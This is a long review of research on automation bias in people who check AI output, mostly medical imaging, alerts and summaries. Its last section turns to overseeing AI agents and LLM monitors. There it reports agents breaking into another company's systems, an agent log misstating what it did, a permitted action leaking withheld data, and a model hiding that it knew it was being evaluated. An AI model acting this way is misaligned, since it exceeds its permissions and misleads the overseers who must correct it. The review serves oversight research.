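| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists improved while they had the AI. Afterwards, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before the AI (an odds ratio of 1.03), once the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists. In the unadjusted results, they appear to have kept more than half of the gain, because those with high detection rates performed most of the procedures in the last phase. The experienced group didn't change significantly in either phase.

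The Norwegian result is some reassurance against lasting harm, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval allows a fall of about five percentage points. They also gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the first that a less careful endoscopist misses.

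Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the loss occurs while endoscopists are using AI for some of their patients and fades after they stop using it. They cite the finding by Troya and colleagues that people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when the screen showed detection boxes. A habit of searching less might carry over to the next patient even when the boxes are off, then disappear after a few weeks of working without them.

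Other results are more favourable to AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced, and endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved faster. Over three years, though, endoscopists may improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study compared only six endoscopists.

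The benefit of AI in mammography also seems to depend on who uses it. Pesapane contrasts the experiment by Taib and colleagues with a study in which AI narrowed a gap in expertise, and sees this as a reason to use AI where no specialist is available. The less experienced endoscopists in Norway and the weaker readers in the older British trial also gained the most.

Researchers could test whether AI erodes skill or only effort by switching it off without notice for some patients and with several weeks' notice for others. If endoscopists did worse only when they had no time to readjust, the problem would be habit. If they still did worse after weeks of working without AI, they would probably have lost some of their skill.

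## How the timing and form of a mark change its effect

A clinic that depends on marking software can still choose when the marks appear and what they look like. Psychologists have compared many such designs, mostly with students because radiologists seldom have time for the thousands of readings needed to compare several displays. For oversight, a design is better if it raises the catch rate without losing much of the help on marked targets.

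### Before or after the first look

US regulators approved early computer-aided detection (CAD) on condition that radiologists read each mammogram unaided before they switched on the marks. With this second-reader display, marks can't draw radiologists' eyes away from an unmarked cancer during the first search, but they have to look at every case twice.

In one laboratory comparison, 20 students each read two sets of 1,000 mammograms. In one set, red boxes were visible from the start; in the other, they appeared only after the student gave a first answer, which the student could then change. Each set included 100 images with a cancer, of which 60 had a box in the right place, 20 had a box somewhere else and 20 had no box. Students missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes were there from the start and 21% when they appeared later, with no significant difference in false alarms.

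This gain is less useful for oversight than it seems, because it came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. Students did no better on cancers without a box, and they missed more of the correctly marked ones (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer. They also had to say only whether the image contained a cancer, not where it was. They averaged 1.25 seconds on the first answer and half a second on the second, which left little time for a new search. Some may have seen a box around healthy tissue, assumed the software had detected something, and changed a wrong "no" to a right "yes". But that should also have produced more false alarms on healthy images with a box, and it didn't, so the result is still puzzling.

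Delaying the software's output until radiologists have read a case themselves doesn't stop it from misleading them. In Pesapane's experiment with six radiologists, wrong suggestions misled them almost as often after their own reading as before it. The German screening programme's alert avoids part of this problem because it appears only after a radiologist has passed a case as normal, so it can prompt a recall but not prevent one.

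The second-reader display also depends on a thorough first look. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested whether people search less carefully when they know that computer marks will follow. Fifty-two people without medical training searched 100 synthetic images for clusters of bright specks, once with marks that appeared after a first search and once without any marks. The 48 people with eye-tracking records covered significantly less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when no marks were coming.

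Even so, they found about as many of the unmarked clusters in both conditions. The comparison of coverage stopped when the marks appeared, so they may have made up the loss afterward. The experiment may also have had too few unmarked clusters to show a drop in detection. In a follow-up with the same type of images, the software left only four of 40 clusters unmarked.

### Marks on request

With an on-request display, the reader sees the software's assessment of a spot only after clicking on it. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, tested whether this helps when targets are rare. They suspected that people who are used to seeing targets marked come to demand more evidence for anything unmarked. If no marks are visible during the search, people have less reason to do this.

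AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes experiments in which students looked for a perfect letter T among Ls and imperfect Ts. The 30 students who used ordinary marks missed more of the targets that the software had left unmarked. The loss was greater when a tenth of the images contained a target than when half did. Another 31 students saw the software's assessment in a text box only after they had selected a spot. The software's misses did not affect their performance, and they gained slightly from the software when targets were rare.

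Drew and colleagues compared each display with unaided search, not with the other display. They also gave students points for good performance, and without that incentive people may not use the software. In another experiment with the red boxes, 19 students could call up the boxes after a first answer, but they did so for only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes were always visible, but their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%.

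On-request marks have a more basic limit because people can't ask about something they haven't noticed. In *Suspicious minds* (2020), Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman had 42 people search synthetic images containing 40 clusters, 36 of which the software could mark on request. People found 66% of the clusters with the software and 67% without it, and they covered about the same share of each image. A typical participant asked about only 15 of the 36 clusters the software could mark.

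The display could also make people too quick to dismiss something they have noticed. When they clicked on a spot and no mark appeared, they reported a target there only about 1% of the time. Nearly all of those spots were harmless, so dismissing them was usually right. But a reader who clicked on a cancer the software had missed would also see no mark. The experiment had four unmarked clusters, too few to show how often people dismissed a real target because no mark appeared.

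Radiologists seem to benefit more. Du-Crow and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists were more accurate with on-request marks than with ordinary ones, and two in which these marks made them more accurate than they were unaided, without increasing recalls. Radiologists know where cancers tend to occur, so they may be better at choosing where to click. However, these results are for overall accuracy, not the catch rate.

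### Graded marks

Detection software usually computes a score for each spot and draws a box if the score passes a threshold. A reader who sees only the box can't tell whether the spot barely passed or passed easily.

A laboratory task with coloured dots shows how much information this throws away. People looked at six clusters of dots and had to pick out a target, which was slightly redder than the others. Simulated software had separate evidence about each cluster, with a d′ of 2.5. If x is a cluster's score, in standard deviations above the average for non-targets, then the score multiplies the odds that the cluster is a target by

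e^(2.5x − 3.125),

where 3.125 is half the square of 2.5. The software drew a ring around any cluster that scored above about 1.28, which included roughly 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets. Someone who sees only the ring should therefore multiply the odds by nine. Yet a score of 1.3 multiplies them by only 1.1, and a score of 3 multiplies them by about 80. Similarly, a missing ring divides the odds by nine, even if the cluster scored 1.2 and the odds should hardly have changed.

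In a graded version, every cluster had a ring whose colour showed its score. People separated targets from non-targets slightly better with these rings than with yes-or-no rings, though the advantage was weaker in a second experiment that included both common and rare targets. In a third experiment, only clusters above the threshold had graded rings, and people still did better than with yes-or-no rings. Clinics could use that version more easily, because marks all over a mammogram would hide the tissue.

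Graded marks of this kind help the reader tell strong suspicions from weak ones, but a target just below the threshold still has no mark, so grading may not improve the catch rate. The dot experiments didn't report how people did on the targets the software missed.

In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), eight British screening readers reread about 10,000 mammograms, first unaided and then with software that drew larger marks for higher scores. When the software correctly marked a cancerous mass, the readers recalled 49 of 52 women if the mark was large and 17 of 24 if it was small. When it marked a mass in a healthy woman, the recall rate was 10% for large marks and 5% for small ones. But a mass with a high score probably also looks more suspicious to a person, so the readers might have recalled the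 same women if all the marks had been the same size.

The readers also recalled 29 of 193 women whose cancers had no correct mark. Gilbert and colleagues' conclusion that missing marks didn't mislead the readers is too strong, because the analysis doesn't show how many of those women the same readers would have recalled without the software. Many of the cancers were also found only years later and may have been invisible at the time.

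### Scores and messages for the whole image

Software can also rate an image as a whole. In a second experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, 43 people searched images using on-request marks, with and without an overall score from 1 to 10. They spent more time on images with high scores and less on images with low scores. On images that scored above 7, they reported over a third more false targets than on the same images without a score, but did not find clearly more real ones.

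Knowing whether a low score makes people miss a target would be more useful for oversight. The experiment couldn't test this because only three of the 40 images with a cluster had a score of 3 or lower, while 28 had a score of 10.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the box with a short text beside the mammogram. If a box does harm only because it draws the eyes to one place, the text should avoid that harm. They divided 152 students into four groups. Two groups saw a message, "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely", only when the software suspected cancer. The other two saw a message on every image, with "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the software did not suspect cancer.

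Overall, students missed more cancers when the software hadn't flagged the image than when it had, though one group showed the opposite and the researchers couldn't explain why. The messages were text and didn't point to a location, so the overall difference can't come from a mark that drew students' eyes to the wrong part of the breast. Part of the difference comes from correct messages helping students, but there was no group without messages to measure how much.

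The gap was larger when every image had a message, and students in those groups missed more cancers in total. Students missed the fewest cancers when they saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and no message on the rest. This suggests that an explicit all-clear does more harm than showing no message, which is a reason for caution about the "normal" tags in the German viewer.

### The number of marks

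A lower threshold marks more cancers but also adds false marks. Suppose software marks all five cancers in 1,000 mammograms and averages one false mark for every two images. Only about 1% of its marks are then correct, so a reader has good reason to give each one little attention. In one analysis, radiologists acted on only 30% of the correct marks.

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists used software that marked 82% of the healthy cases. Some of the other mammograms came from women who later developed cancer but whose scans earlier readers had passed as normal. The software raised the radiologists' recall rate from 32.2% to 42.1% for these women and from 16.9% to 23.9% for healthy women. These rates give a d′ of about 0.5 both with and without the software. The marks made radiologists more willing to recall women, as they seem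 to have done in the American clinics, but no better at telling who had cancer.

In the dot task, one setting marked 95% of targets and 20% of non-targets, and another marked 80% and 5%. People separated targets from non-targets about equally well with either setting. Only 12 people took part, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

### Warnings

A warning is easy to give and requires no change to the software. Before an experiment with simulated cancers and red boxes, 40 people read a sentence about the boxes. Half read that the boxes greatly helped people find cancers, and half read that using the boxes incorrectly was likely to make them miss a cancer. The two groups made about the same number of errors.

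Another 40 people read stronger instructions. Half read that the boxes had been accurate and that they should use them. The other half read that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them. The second group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and made fewer false alarms when a healthy image had a box. They still benefited from correct boxes. They averaged 1.6 seconds per image and the first group averaged 1.7, so a longer search can't explain the improvement.

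Everyone received some instruction, so the warning may have helped one group, or the praise may have made the other rely on the boxes too much. The warning made no measurable difference to the detection of cancers without a box. When the experimenters repeated the test with cancer in only one image in ten, the warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. People can apply the warning when they see a box, but nothing reminds them of it when an image has none.

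A hospital can't sensibly buy software and tell its radiologists to ignore it. Having them practice with the software's errors may be more realistic. Students who had seen the spacecraft aid fail checked it more thoroughly afterwards. Gilbert and colleagues trained their readers for two months on sets of mammograms in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, so that they would learn to dismiss false marks when cancer was uncommon. Similar sets could include enough cancers that the software failed to mark for readers to practice finding them.

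### Software that responds to the reader

Software could also wait until the reader has written a report, then point only to what the report leaves out. *Collaborative Integration of AI and Human Expertise to Improve Detection* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes CoRaX, a system of this kind for chest X-rays. CoRaX identifies abnormalities in the image and compares them with those in the radiologist's report. If the report omits one, CoRaX estimates its location from a recording of the radiologist's gaze and prompts the radiologist to look again.

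In two tests on 271 films, with abnormalities deleted from the reports, CoRaX identified 71 of 93 abnormalities deleted at random (76%) and 115 of 146 that had been harder to judge (79%). It made nine false referrals in the first test and ten in the second. Locating the abnormalities was more difficult. In the second test, 33 of the 125 referrals were either false or pointed to the wrong place.

RSNA's *Collaborative AI Targets Perceptual Misses in Chest Radiography* reports that radiologists accepted almost 86% of the referrals in the first test, but no radiologist responded to any of them. The researchers inferred acceptance from the original reports, and the 86% includes cases in which CoRaX correctly made no referral.

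The simulated misses also leave out search errors. Radiologists had originally mentioned every abnormality that the researchers deleted, so they had presumably looked at each one. A gaze recording can't show where an abnormality is if the radiologist never looked near it. Awasthi and colleagues designed CoRaX for recognition and decision errors, which it might handle better than search errors.

CoRaX can point out only what its own model detects. If a hospital used the same model to draw the initial marks, a cancer the model missed would get neither a mark nor a referral. Feedback based on gaze alone, as in Kundel and Nodine's experiment and the EYE-SIGHT trial, doesn't have this limit, because no software has to recognise the nodule or polyp.

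### Which step each measure can change

The table shows the step at which each measure is most likely to act. The experiments seldom tested this directly, so most entries in the second column are inferences from how the display works.

| Measure | Step | Evidence from trained readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marks after a first look | Looking | Wrong advice still misled six radiologists when it came after their own reading |
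| Marks on request | Looking and judgment | Better overall accuracy, but no separate result for unmarked cancers |
| Graded marks | Judgment | More recalls with larger marks, but no comparison with marks of equal size |
| More marks | Noticing and judgment | More recalls, but no better discrimination |
| Strong warning | Judgment | Tested on students only |
| Feedback on where the eyes went | Looking in colonoscopy, noticing on chest X-rays | More adenomas found in a randomised trial, and better results in one study of radiologists |
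| Referral after the report (CoRaX) | Noticing and judgment | Simulated misses only |

None of the experiments described here compared how many unmarked cancers trained readers caught with different displays. Researchers could do this with a set like the one Taib and colleagues used. One group of readers would see the marks from the start, a second would see them only after a first look, and a third would read without marks. If the researchers also tracked the readers' eyes, they could check whether radiologists, like the students, search less of the image when they know marks are coming.

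## How alerts, draft reports and summaries filter by text

A summary can replace the material it describes, whereas a box on an X-ray leaves the image in place. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, observe that an omission "leaves no text to point at". For example, a summary that omits a patient's penicillin allergy reads as smoothly as one for a patient with no allergy.

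Readers can usually check the source behind an alert or draft report more easily than the source behind a summary. A doctor who gets a drug alert can look up the drug in a few clicks, and a draft X-ray report usually appears beside the X-ray. Someone reading a summary often has to find and open the original documents. Many people who oversee AI agents have to do the same. Code reviewers already have the code in front of them, so an AI's comments on it work much like marks on an image.

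Logging which documents people open is easier than tracking their eyes. But *SearchLog* (2026) notes that people now read AI summaries on search pages without clicking on any source, so click logs no longer show everything they used.

### Prescribing with alerts

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), 120 Australian medical students prescribed for simulated patients. Each scenario listed three or eight medicines, one of which could seriously harm the patient. The students had to leave that one out and prescribe the rest. They could look up any medicine in the software's built-in reference, which contained enough information to identify the danger.

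Every student did a short and a long scenario under each of three conditions, in random order. In one condition, the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In another, it gave no warning about that medicine and a false one about a safe medicine. In the third, the software was switched off, and the students knew this. The researchers had told them that alerts could be wrong and that they should trust the reference if an alert disagreed with it.

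Students spent 34% of their time on the drug references when they had no alerts, 26.6% when the alerts were wrong and 18.2% when the alerts were correct. In a short scenario, which took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds, the difference between no alerts and wrong alerts is about 12 seconds. These figures are imperfect because reading and dismissing an alert also takes time, which lowers the share spent on references even if a student reads them for just as long.

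Significantly fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine in the references when the software had failed to flag it than when they had no alerts. When the software had correctly flagged it, they looked it up about as often as without alerts, though they spent much less of their time on references overall. The alerts therefore seem to have steered what students checked, much as a box steers a reader's eyes. But the wrong alerts always combined a missing warning with a false one, so we can't tell whether the missing warning reassured students or the false one distracted them.

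Students who didn't look up the dangerous medicine were generally more likely to prescribe it. But of those who did look it up, 35% prescribed it when they had no alerts, and 46% did so when the software had failed to warn them. Similarly, when the software gave a false warning, 45.9% of students who looked up the safe medicine wrongly left it out. Lyell and colleagues compare these errors to "looking-but-not-seeing" in the spacecraft simulation. However, some students may have read the relevant passage and judged that it didn't apply to the patient, which the log wouldn't show.

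Students who prescribed the dangerous medicine spent 24.7% of their time on references, compared with 28.4% for those who avoided it. Students who followed false warnings spent 23.6%, compared with 29.7% for those who made no error. This doesn't prove that reading more prevented errors, since a student who already suspected a medicine had good reason to look it up. The effect of alerts on checking is better established, because the same students worked with and without them.

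### X-ray reports that an AI has already filled in

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, the study of bedside chest films mentioned earlier, had four novices and four more experienced residents report on the same 35 films three times, at least two weeks apart. In the first session, they typed free text. In the second, they filled in a form with eight items, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the left lung. In the third, an AI had already filled in the form and they could change its answers.

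The researchers compared the reports with the majority opinion of six experts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| | Free text | Empty form | Form filled in by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with experts, all readers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Novices | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Experienced readers | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
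| Time per film, all readers | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Novices' gaze on the image | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Novices' gaze on the report | 13.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.1 s |
| Experienced readers' gaze on the image | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |
| Experienced readers' gaze on the report | 9.2 s | 3.9 s | 4.2 s |

Readers gave the image a larger share of their attention when they had a form. The share rose from 68% with free text to 74% with either form for novices, and from 47% to about 61% for experienced readers. But the total time novices spent looking at the image was only about half as long when the AI had filled in the form as when it was empty. With so few readers, that drop wasn't statistically significant. Everyone also used the AI's form last, on films they had already seen twice, so practice may explain some of the drop.

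Practice is a less likely explanation for the gain in accuracy, because agreement with the experts barely changed between the first two sessions. But the AI alone scored 0.81, so a reader could have beaten every group by accepting all its answers without looking at the films. The overall scores show that readers' changes made the reports worse on balance, but not how often readers corrected the AI's mistakes. The researchers had described the AI as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers said they had little trust in it.

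The form clearly affected where readers looked, whoever filled it in. They concentrated on the middle and lower parts of the lungs, which the questions were about, and tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the lungs and heart. The form had no space for a collapsed lung or a bone abnormality, although the version used in the hospital does. The study didn't test whether readers missed such findings, but a form that narrows the search this way could cause misses even if all the AI's answers were correct.

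### Draft replies and summaries

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and others asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains that four drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed them. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a catch rate of 25–35%.

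Every message came with a draft, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made without one. The edits also don't show whether a doctor missed an error or noticed it and thought it harmless.

According to Fox and colleagues, doctors in Biro's planted-error study caught omissions about as often as outright errors. This counts against the common view, stated in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, that missing information is harder to detect than invented content. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, also suggests that omissions are especially difficult to catch because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Biro's study used only four flawed drafts, which is too few to settle the matter. A doctor can also work out from a patient's question what a good reply should include, whereas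 someone reading a summary of an unfamiliar record has no such guide.

False statements in a summary can be just as hard to catch without the source. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary which stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. Nothing in the sentence would have made a reader suspicious, but a clinician who checked the full record found that the doctor had increased the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test.

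Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record* cites a study in which review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But an omission, such as a missing allergy, is harder to notice than a misheard word, which often looks wrong on the page.

Omissions are also the most common error in notes by AI scribes, which draft a record of a consultation from what was said. In three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54–86% of errors. Fox and colleagues tested whether other AI models could catch them, using pairs of notes that differed only in one fact. When the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, the models told it from the correct one 79–94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When a fact was missing, they did so 50–63% of the time.

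Rewording the question didn't solve the problem. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but they still flagged only 25% or 37% of the notes with omissions, depending on the version. People may not have the same difficulty, but the method is similar to an unaided first look at an X-ray and might help them for the same reason, since an overseer who decides what a summary should contain before reading it has something definite to look for.

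In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians answered questions about patients' records with and without summaries. The summaries didn't save significant time, and some physicians disregarded them entirely because of small apparent inaccuracies. Yet 87.5% said the summaries would make them faster, so users' impressions are a poor measure of a summary's effect.

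### Reviewing code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans wrote all the code, but highlighted labels attributed some segments to an AI. Each segment had a label for some reviewers and not for others, so differences in the code couldn't explain the results.

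Reviewers looked longer at labeled code, spending about 15 seconds (60%) more on one 25-line segment and 5 seconds (a third) more on a six-line segment. Their eye jumps within the code were no shorter, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the reviewers read it no more thoroughly. Jump length is a rough measure of care, because someone who reads the same lines twice can make jumps of the same length both times.

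So a label can make people look more, unlike the alerts in the prescribing experiment, which made them check less. The label identified who or what wrote the code without suggesting that the rest was safe. It also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and some reviewers looked back and forth between the two, so some of the extra time may have come from this comparison rather than suspicion.

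Twelve of the 32 also said that they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more looked for poor style, and those who trusted it less looked for faulty logic. Such expectations could determine which faults reviewers recognise even when they look at the same lines. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the reviewers found.

Written comments on code are closer to the marks on a mammogram. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code on their own, starting from a ChatGPT review, or starting from a review the researchers had written to cover all the major issues. The developers accepted 89% of the issues the AI raised and concentrated on the places its review pointed to. The AI review did little to help them find serious problems and didn't save them time. The researchers warn that developers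 may overlook the rest of the code, as people overlooked unmarked targets in Drew's first experiment.

A review that appears only on request might reduce this risk, but developers may not want it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at a Swedish company in which developers generally preferred to see the AI's review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) lists controlled studies of automation bias in reviewers of AI-written code as research that is still needed.

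### Explanations and active checking

Many systems explain their advice, partly so that people can recognise when it is wrong. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations seldom achieve this. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Complex explanations take effort to follow, and simplifying them can hide uncertainty. Explanations can also narrow attention. In one study, radiologists seem to have focused on the areas that a heatmap highlighted and neglected others. A written explanation also comes from the same system as the advice, so if the system missed a fact, the explanation will probably leave it out too.

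Romeo and Conti describe an exception in which people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations could reduce their overreliance on it, particularly when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. An explanation may help people catch errors if it makes checking an answer easier than working it out.

There is more evidence for requiring people to do some of the work. In an experiment by Buçinca and others, 199 people chose ingredient substitutes for meals. Those who had to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who simply saw it with an explanation or an indication of uncertainty. They also found the system more demanding and liked it less. But another study in the review found that people who answer first may cling to their own answer or, if the AI agrees with it, trust the AI too much later.

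The studies in the review most often measured automation bias by how often people agreed with a wrong recommendation. Agreement mainly reflects their final decisions and doesn't show whether they examined the evidence first. It is also of little use for studying omissions, which give people no wrong statement to agree with.

One of the 35 studies did record what people opened. In *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (2023), 93 people, most of them students, used an AI dashboard to choose the best five of ten job applicants. In each of two tasks, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. The first page showed only the dashboard's ratings and a few keywords, so people had to open other pages to find the mistakes.

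People who opened more of the detailed pages chose more of the right applicants, with correlations of 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. But more conscientious people might both check more and choose better, so the experimenters also tried to increase checking directly by warning one group that the system could make errors. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with eight for people who received no warning. The warned group also rated their own decisions more highly, but they didn't choose significantly more of the right applicants. All groups averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement. Telling people they were legally responsible for the decision had no significant effect on checking or accuracy.

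The experimenters also compared a single overall score for each applicant with separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People who saw the single score spent less time only on the first page, where there was less to read. They opened the detailed pages about as often as the others and chose equally well. The result therefore doesn't show that a condensed display reduces checking, although Romeo and Conti count it as evidence of that. A condensed display may do little harm when people know that it leaves things out and can easily open the details.

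## What the evidence implies for people who oversee AI models

An AI agent can browse websites, edit files and run programs for hours before anyone checks its work. In late 2026, reviewers usually see a log of the agent's actions, a summary of its reasoning, a request to approve the next step, or an alert from another model. They seldom see everything the agent read and did. They are more like a doctor reading a summary of a patient's record than a radiologist looking at an X-ray.

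### Current displays

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for agents that use a web browser, combines several of these displays on one screen. It shows a plan, a line of text for each action, short summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). The agent stops and asks for approval before an action that it can't undo.

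A request for approval may show little of what approving it would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user cannot tell from the request that approving it would send the data they wanted to withhold.

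Someone responsible for many agents has to rely more on alerts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring can trigger automated safeguards or human review when it detects worrying behaviour. The monitor is now commonly a language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). OpenAI has such a monitor, but it wasn't running in July 2026 when the company's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's report that the monitor would have "paged our security team" more than a day before the break-in.

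Anthropic also translates a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to put a list of internal values into words and a second to reconstruct the values from those words. The closer the reconstruction, the better the pair scores. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented being under evaluation but didn't mention it in its written output. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic uses in production but aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

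The table sorts these displays by whether they mark, select or replace the underlying material.

| Display | Form of filtering | What the overseer can still check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlights on a log or screenshot | Marking | The rest of the log or screenshot |
| Alerts, ranked or unranked | Selecting | Cases without an alert, if there is time |
| Request for approval | Selecting the moment, and often replacing the history | The log, if the display includes it |
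| Log written by the agent | Replacing | The files and websites the agent used |
| Summary of reasoning | Replacing | The full reasoning text, if the developer provides it |
| Internal activity translated into text | Replacing | Lists of numbers, or separate tests of the model |

A log is closer to raw material when software separate from the agent records its actions. In one Magentic-UI session, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart. The user believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

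Written reasoning can also be incomplete, and even a perfect summary of it would leave out whatever the model didn't write down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI finds GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### An argument by analogy

The experiments in hospitals and cockpits suggest the following argument about these displays:

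1. People who use marking software miss more of the targets it leaves unmarked than they would miss unaided.
2. People who oversee AI work under similar conditions, with rare errors, a usually reliable system and little time.
3. Their displays leave out some of the system's errors.
4. They will therefore miss more of those errors than if they had examined the underlying material.

Laboratory experiments, including some with radiologists, support the claim about marking software fairly well, but records from routine screening don't clearly show the same loss. The best evidence for text is that medical students were less likely to look up a dangerous medicine when their software failed to flag it.

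The working conditions are similar in only some jobs. In the first Magentic-UI study, ten of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices ended with a wrong answer, so errors were common. But as agents become more reliable, their overseers will be more like screening radiologists, who miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Time is often short as well. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds to decide on a request that came with only a brief description. German radiologists spent about as long on a mammogram tagged "normal".

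There is good evidence that AI summaries contain errors, though the rate varies widely. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined AI research assistants for unfaithful statements and faulty citations. The mistake rate was 0.9% for one system's component that summarised documents one at a time, and 62% for another system's component that summarised all the documents found by a search. AI auditors can also overlook what a report leaves out. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for long research projects, describes a test in which researchers deleted a report's warning that an agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits of that report missed the deletion, although the evidence was still in the agent's records.

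The conclusion is less certain than the premises because it assumes that the overseer could have examined the underlying material directly. A radiologist can read a mammogram without software, but people who oversee AI often have no comparable way to examine the material themselves.

### No scene to fall back on

For overseers of AI models, experiments that recorded whether people opened the source are a better guide than findings about how marks draw the eyes across a scene. Those findings don't carry over directly, because someone who distrusts a summary of an agent's work can at best open more text, and when a model's internal state is translated into words, the original is a list of numbers that nobody can read.

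People who supervise web agents are an intermediate case, since they can see the website as well as the agent's plan. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on 16 kinds of manipulative web design, such as trick questions and default settings that work against the user. People supervising an agent did better than people working alone on ten of them and worse on two, and both groups avoided the other four every time. The paper reports that supervisors did better on 14, which is right only if the four ties are counted.

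However, participants asked whether they had noticed a manipulative design said "no" more often when supervising (66% against 59%). Several had looked only at the product the agent chose, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." The researchers call this attentional tunnelling. The agent's route may also have included fewer manipulative designs, and people can be reluctant to say they noticed something.

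People could avoid more tricks while being less aware of them, because they often protected themselves by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They didn't need to identify the trick. But watching for unexpected behavior won't help when a harmful action looks normal, as in the invoice example.

### More than anyone can read

After the Hugging Face break-in, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done in that one incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts, according to Henry. One person reading them all in six eight-hour days would have had just over two minutes for each.

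So overseers often have to choose between filtered material and a tiny sample of raw material. We can't tell from the mammography experiments which is better, because their unaided readers saw every image in full.

### Errors that the system and its filter share

The model that does an agent's work may also summarise it, whereas software that marks X-rays did not produce the X-ray. If the model misunderstood the instructions, it will probably describe the result as what the user wanted. A separate monitor may also be similar to the agent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says it is typical for one frontier agent to monitor another. The models that translate another model's internal activity start as copies of that model, and their training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that these descriptions can contain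 false claims and need independent checks.

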